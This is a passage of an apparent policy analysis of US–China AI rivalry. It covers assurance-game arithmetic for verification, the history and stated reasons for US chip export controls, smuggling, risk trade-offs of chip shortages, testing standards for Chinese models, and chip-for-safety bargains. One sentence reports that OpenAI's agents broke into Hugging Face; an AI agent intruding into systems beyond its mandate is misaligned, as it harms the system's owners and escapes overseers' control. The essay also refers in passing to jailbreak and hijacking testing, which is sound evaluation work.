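If the other country's AI really is dangerous, it would be a mistake for officials to stop saying so in order to protect talks. In the assurance game, a country that wrongly trusts a careless rival gets 0, the worst result.

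The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge program to develop the weapons the convention banned. The convention had no inspections, so other countries had no reliable way to detect the program. A Chinese or American promise to keep humans in charge of military AI could fail in the same way.

In the assurance game, American officials lose by either overestimating or underestimating the chance that China is careful. Suppose the true chance is 50 percent, but reassuring speeches convince them it is 80 percent. They choose to be careful and get an average payoff of 2, when being careless would have given them 2.5. If the true chance is 80 percent but alarming speeches convince them it is 50 percent, they choose to be careless and get 2.8 instead of 3.2. The losses, 0.5 and 0.4, are similar, so officials should aim for accuracy rather than friendliness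 or suspicion.

Verification reduces the loss from being wrong. Suppose inspections have a probability *q* of catching a careless country early enough for the careful one to become careless too, giving each a payoff of 2. In the assurance game, being careful is then the better choice when *p* is above 2(1 − *q*)/(3 − *q*). In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

| Chance that inspections catch carelessness | Trust needed in the assurance game | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
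|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | Being careful never pays |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

With good enough inspections, it can make sense for a country to be careful even if it thinks its rival is probably cheating. Verification can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which restraint is possible, if the chance of detection is above one in three. The calculation assumes that inspectors catch cheating in time and never raise false alarms. Both assumptions are optimistic for AI, since a company could train a dangerous model in a data center that inspectors don't know about.

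American testers can already download Kimi K3 and measure how well it attacks computers, whether or not Moonshot cooperates, but Chinese testers can't do the same with Claude Mythos 5. In this respect, the open-weight models that American officials warn about are easier to check than the American models that worry Beijing. Unreleased models are much harder to check in either country.

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be very hard to verify. Even an inspector who watched an attack might not be able to tell whether the human who approved the list of targets had read it. The incident channel is a better place to start. After a break-in, the government of the country where the agent originated could send records of what the agent did, and the victim's investigators could compare them with their own records.

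## How threat portrayals enter the case for export controls

In the week Donald Trump traveled to Shenzhen in November 2026, his administration barred Chinese companies from renting large numbers of advanced American chips abroad without a license. Officials prepared for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The rule added to four years of *export controls*, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or technology abroad.

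Supporters of the chip controls mainly argue that they keep chips from the Chinese military, keep the United States ahead, and make AI safer. Each reason calls for a different rule. An official worried about the military would also refuse chips to civilian companies that might pass them on. An official who wanted to stay ahead could sell China older chips and hold back the newest. An official who cared mainly about safety would ask how careful each buyer was, and might restrict xAI before Alibaba, since xAI scored lower in the Future of Life Institute's index.

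### Four years of tightening and loosening

The current controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to China, and the bureau said it would refuse most applications. Nvidia then designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and in 2023 the bureau rewrote its limits to cover those too. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of these slower chips.

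| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for advanced chips going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that cover Nvidia's slower chips, and more countries | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing worldwide | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia built to meet the 2023 limits | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
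| July 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Entity List limits extended to companies that listed ones own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the ownership rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licenses | Looser |
| November 9, 2026 | Ownership rule suspended until January 10, 2027 | Looser |
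| November 19, 2026 | Licenses for renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

As a condition of the H200 sales, Nvidia had to pay the United States 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That payment makes sense if the aim is to earn money from a chip Washington considers safe to sell, but it does not make the chip less useful to an army or a careless developer.

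The bureau extended the suspension of the ownership rule in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), ten days before the rental rule took effect. A Chinese official who read both notices could reasonably have wondered which way American policy was heading. Hindustan Times reported that the administration was divided over how to regulate sales of advanced chips abroad.

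The rental rule applies when a data center, or several linked ones, gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A university laboratory could stay below that, but a company training a frontier model could not. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the sender meets reporting requirements.

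### The reasons in the official texts

In 2022 the bureau justified the controls on military and human rights grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to plan operations, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear weapons and monitor its citizens. The controls also covered civilian buyers because China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use made it hard to know where a chip would end up.

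The aim of keeping a lead is more visible in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau cited a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. But it still presented the lead as a military matter, arguing that China wanted AI to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

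The clearest safety reason for export controls is in the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the bureau warned that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" who wanted weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on biological data could give an amateur instructions for making a weapon and help when something went wrong. To address this misuse risk, the bureau controlled the weights of the strongest closed models as well as chips. The argument doesn't depend on Chinese developers being careless, because the danger would be the same if the amateur used a stolen American model.

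The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which replaced it, again focuses on what a hostile state might do: build better weapons, spy through computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The bureau exempted systems that recommend products or videos because it thought they posed less of a threat.

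In the opening justifications of these four rules, the bureau relies almost entirely on one of the five claims people make when they call a country's AI unsafe, hostile use by the state. Misuse plays a small part in the 2025 rule. The bureau doesn't argue there that Chinese companies test their models less than American ones do, or that a Chinese model might escape control. Washington's official reason to withhold chips would therefore remain even if Alibaba made its models as hard to jailbreak as Claude.

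Portrayals of Chinese models as insecure or badly guarded matter more in the political argument. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Just Security, August 2026), Daniel Remler listed weak safeguards, security flaws and party propaganda, then called for stronger export controls to "throttle" Chinese AI development. A legislator who has heard that Chinese models help hackers is likely to find a chip ban easier to support, even though the ban has a different legal basis.

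### A safety case in five premises

Someone who wants to defend chip controls on safety grounds needs roughly these premises:

1. Chinese developers are less careful than American ones.
2. A shortage of chips limits what they can build.
3. Export controls keep enough chips from them to slow them down.
4. Slowing them down lowers the total risk from AI.
5. American developers use their longer lead to make AI safer.

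Chinese companies document fewer precautions than the leading American ones, though test results vary more between companies than between the two countries. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts for the Asia Society of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, further supports the premise. It reports that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a legal obligation and gave loss of control little attention. That description may already be too harsh for DeepSeek, whose December policy covers loss of control.

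Carelessness about safety can't by itself justify a chip ban aimed only at China, because by the same reasoning Washington should consider limiting the chips that xAI can buy. Most people who support the ban but would reject limits on xAI are relying on another reason, usually fear of the Chinese state.

### Chips, smuggling and rented data centers

Chips do limit Chinese developers. People in Shanghai who work with Huawei's AI chips described them as about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100. Chinese developers still trained frontier models mostly on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they used through partners abroad (Graylin and colleagues). Adapting a model to Huawei's chips also takes engineers away from other work.

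Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 system links up to 8,192 chips, which speeds up training at considerable expense but does less to lower the cost of answering each user. Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. Triolo expected Moonshot and Alibaba to shift smaller jobs to Huawei first and keep their biggest training runs on Nvidia chips for as long as they could get them. Congressional projections put a Chinese equivalent of Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping the H200.

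Distillation partly makes up for the chip shortage, and chip controls don't prevent it. A developer that trains on Claude's answers can skip some expensive experiments. Better blocking of distillation reportedly helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, so protecting a model's outputs may slow a Chinese competitor about as much as another limit on chips would.

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and noted that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The second statement is more believable because Huang had a strong commercial reason to stick to the first.

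The research firm SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, that is around a million chips.

Smuggling on that scale shows that chips get past the controls, but not that the controls have no effect. Smuggled chips cost more, and Chinese developers still trail American ones by several months. The rental rule is already having an effect. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out, and Moonshot expects to release major models less often if it loses its computing power abroad.

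Graylin concluded that the controls hamper Chinese companies, which haven't fully escaped them, but that each further restriction will probably achieve less. Critics of the controls go further and argue that China will keep its workarounds even if the United States reverses its rules. In 2018, within weeks of American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE, Xi told scientists that China couldn't get core technologies by buying or begging for them. Controls may thus delay China by a few years but leave it with a chip industry that Washington can't influence. That tradeoff is worse for someone who expects the greatest dangers in 2035 than for someone who expects them in 2028.

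### Does a shortage of chips cut safety testing?

Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American controls make Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power have less left for testing. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power.

The simple risk formula shows how large this effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of export controls. If a Chinese model has a capability for harm of 10, its safeguards fail 40 percent of the time, and exposure is held at 1, its risk is 10 × 0.4 = 4. If controls cut its capability to 8, the risk falls to 3.2. But if the developer also tests less and the failure rate rises to 50 percent, the risk returns to 8 × 0.5 = 4.

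If controls reduce capability by a fraction *c*, they lower the risk only if the failure rate rises by a fraction smaller than *c*/(1 − *c*).

| Cut in capability | Rise in the failure rate that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

Small delays are easy to cancel out, while a large one probably lowers the risk even if testing suffers badly.

Export controls could also increase exposure, because a company without enough chips to serve its users can publish its weights and let others run the model. If a chip shortage led a developer to do this and exposure rose by a quarter, the risk would be 8 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 4, even with no change in testing. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish weights, so nobody can say how much of their openness comes from the controls.

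The people who blamed missing tests on a chip shortage have an interest in getting more chips, and they offered no figures. Some tests are also so cheap that a shortage doesn't explain why they weren't run. One long hacking exercise cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at list prices, so 200 runs would cost $9,200. Zhipu, the model's developer, raised about $2 billion. Companies with plenty of chips can also neglect safety, as xAI's grades show, and a laboratory given more chips might well use them all for a bigger model.

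The claim that a chip shortage makes models less safe is more plausible for safety work that uses a lot of computing power. Filters that check each request and answer take up chips that could serve paying customers, and repeating part of a training run to fix a dangerous behavior can be very expensive. Adapting a model to Huawei's chips can also take engineers months that they could have spent attacking it to find flaws. So a shortage probably does some harm to safety, but there's no good evidence that it raises the failure rate by a quarter.

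Under the rental rule, data centers already serving Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face possible export restrictions. Researchers could see whether the rule affects how much testing developers publish by comparing Moonshot and other affected developers, before and after that date, with Chinese developers that never relied on rented chips.

This does little to undermine the military case for controls. If the Chinese army uses an AI model to attack another country's computers, the victim is better off if the model is weaker, regardless of how much the developer spent on jailbreak tests. This is partly why the military argument holds up better than the safety argument.

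### Does a lead buy time for safety?

In principle, a lead could give American developers time for extra tests. With a seven-month lead, they can spend three months on those tests and still release first, but with a one-month lead, the same three months would put them behind.

But American AI companies are also racing each other. If OpenAI were seven months ahead of DeepSeek but only three weeks ahead of Anthropic, spending three extra months on tests would make it lose its lead over Anthropic, and restricting DeepSeek's access to chips wouldn't prevent that. A national lead gives a company time for safety only if its American competitors slow down too, by agreement or because the government makes them.

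American companies have sometimes used their lead for safety. Anthropic let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview to repair flaws instead of releasing it to the public, and both OpenAI and Anthropic held up training in November. Anthropic's two-month delay used up between a quarter and a half of the four-to-eight-month lead.

For most of the period since 2022, though, the companies had a lead and did not slow down. They weakened their promises to pause, citing competitors. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July despite the lead. When Bessent argued in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, he treated the lead as something to preserve, but American developers can't use it to improve safety if they may never give any of it up.

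Rendall and colleagues point to a further danger, which is that states have sometimes gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that governments would do this over AI today, since most officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war. They also cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and a government that followed it would use its lead to speed up development.

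The fifth premise is therefore the weakest, although the delays in November made it stronger than it had been a year earlier. The US government could strengthen it further by requiring American developers to spend some of the time gained from chip controls on safety work, but none of the four chip rules links the controls to safety work.

### Moonshot, sanctions and the chip bills

The July accusations against Moonshot concerned how it had built Kimi K3, not how the model behaves. According to Remler, Kratsios said that the company got advanced chips directly, used others in Thailand, and distilled Claude Fable 5. A model's safety does not depend on whether its chips were smuggled or obtained legally.

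The three accusations also differ legally. Sending restricted chips to China without a license breaks American export rules. Renting them in Thailand was less clearly illegal before November. The bureau's claims about the legal status of such rentals under the old rules were contestable, according to Morrison Foerster. Distillation involves no chips, so neither the rental rule nor an ordinary chip ban covers it.

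In July, Bessent threatened to use both sanctions and the Entity List. Zhipu's experience suggests that the list alone wouldn't stop Moonshot. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, and the company has since gone public, trained GLM-5.2 and moved some of its work to Huawei's chips. Treasury sanctions can be much harsher, since they can freeze a company's assets and cut it off from dollar payments. They could make Moonshot's next model much harder to fund, but they wouldn't affect existing copies of Kimi K3.

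Congress may go beyond the administration. The House's final version of the annual defense bill contains three chip bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as first written in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location. The Match Act is part of the same effort to stop companies such as Nvidia and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from selling advanced chips and equipment to China. As of December 9, Congress was on track to pass the package within days.

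Anger at Nvidia gave the bills their final push. Lawmakers had asked Huang whether he knowingly helped divert chips to China, and prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, took part in smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rental rule the first policy response to the scandal. In 2025, Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure out of the defense bill. The sudden change had more to do with evidence of smuggling than with any new finding about the safety of Chinese models.

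### Test, set standards, then restrict

Remler opposes an immediate ban on Chinese models. He argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies, and that nobody can recall weights people have already downloaded. His plan starts with quick public testing. When DeepSeek released R1, CAISI tested it within a week, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 took days. Remler estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

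The government would then work with American developers to set standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political alignment with an adversary. Cloud companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first, and federal agencies could later write them into contracts, which is how cybersecurity guidance for defense contractors became binding. Remler's examples suggest that customers need the help. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly said it tested a Chinese model before hosting it, and its documentation now leaves it to customers to evaluate such models.

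Finally, the Commerce Department could use the test results to restrict particular developers, models or uses. It has two precedents. In 2024 it banned software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a category of Chinese and Russian technology for connected cars.

The plan has an advantage over most threat portrayals because a Chinese developer could in principle pass the tests, though Remler thinks none would come close today. He may be right about the full set of tests, but GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, and Grok did very badly against jailbreaks. A fair standard would keep some American models out of sensitive systems too. Remler accepts this in principle, since he wants the same standards for models from every country.

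His two precedents don't fit the plan equally well. The Kaspersky ban rested on Russian law and would have applied however well the software worked. If Washington treated Moonshot the same way, test results would hardly matter, and better safeguards wouldn't get the company off the list. That would be reasonable for a defense ministry's computers, where the main concern is the state's power over a developer, but much harder to justify for a hotel chatbot.

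Remler also wants to "go on offense" by denying chips to Chinese developers and sanctioning the companies that distill. These measures don't depend on test results, so a developer that passed every test could still be denied chips.

### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic, an American company, suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds. The suspension seems to have been short, since outside researchers were testing Fable 5 in July.

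The order shows that officials can use export law to slow the leading developers as well as their rivals. It came closer to being a safety measure than any of the chip rules, because it applied to one of the most capable models available instead of a weaker competitor. But "national security" could refer to criminals misusing the model or to a foreign army copying it. Extra safeguards might deal with the first problem, while the second could require limits on who has access.

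Five months later, the rental rule removed the Diffusion Rule's export category for the weights of strong closed models. Under that category, developers would at least have known in advance which models needed a license.

### Beijing's own controls

China has begun to use export controls for AI too. In July, while its commerce ministry was accusing Washington of hegemonism, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter limits on exports of advanced models and chip technology. Officials had already met with large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. In October, the ministries proposed banning exports of malicious-code tools.

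Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing weights. He suggested that they hadn't heard of the plan, that officials disagreed about it, or that it was narrower than the reports implied. The October proposal fits the last explanation best. A broad ban would also be costly, because a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad.

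The proposed ban on malicious-code tools has a clearer connection to misuse than the American chip rules do. It would do little to reassure a foreign government that feared Chinese agencies' own use of the tools. If Beijing went further and kept its best models at home, American companies would have fewer Chinese models to depend on, and criminals abroad would have fewer to download. Outside testers would also lose their best way of checking what Chinese developers can build.

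### Trading chips for safety commitments

Washington already bargains with its export controls. It suspended the ownership rule as part of the trade truce with Beijing and allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. It could in principle ask for safety commitments instead.

American visitors to Shanghai most often heard requests to take companies off American blacklists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against listings they considered unjustified, while Huawei had accepted its listing as permanent. Several Chinese contacts also supported an international standard for safety tests, modeled on the work of the UN's nuclear inspectors. Graylin proposes removing a few less sensitive companies from the lists on a trial basis. The two countries would also agree on terms for reporting incidents and on tests that both would accept. Washington could relist a company that broke its promises.

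American critics answer that delisting gives away real capability in return for goodwill. Chinese regulators still think of safety largely as control of content, so shared standards could make censorship look respectable. Also, if Washington withholds chips because the Chinese army might use them, as it officially says, a promise from Alibaba to test for biological risks doesn't address the concern.

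Chinese contacts told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. They have reason for doubt, because Washington restricted the H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Beijing would also take a risk if it slowed its own chip industry in exchange for American chips that a new president or Congress could cut off.

The Treasury may be in the best position to weigh such a trade. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side in the September talks, and the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rental rule (the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). But Graylin thinks Washington lacks the officials to carry out a technical deal and the political support to sustain one. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, negotiators will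 also be unable to offer Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months.

Access to rented chips would be easier to trade for safety commitments than chips shipped to China. The bureau reviews applications under the rental rule case by case, so it could license a data center in Malaysia to serve Alibaba for six months on the condition that Alibaba let outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities. If Alibaba broke the agreement, the data center could cut it off the same day, though Alibaba would keep any model it had already trained. Alibaba would also risk the data center learning about its training methods and Washington ending the license over an unrelated trade dispute.
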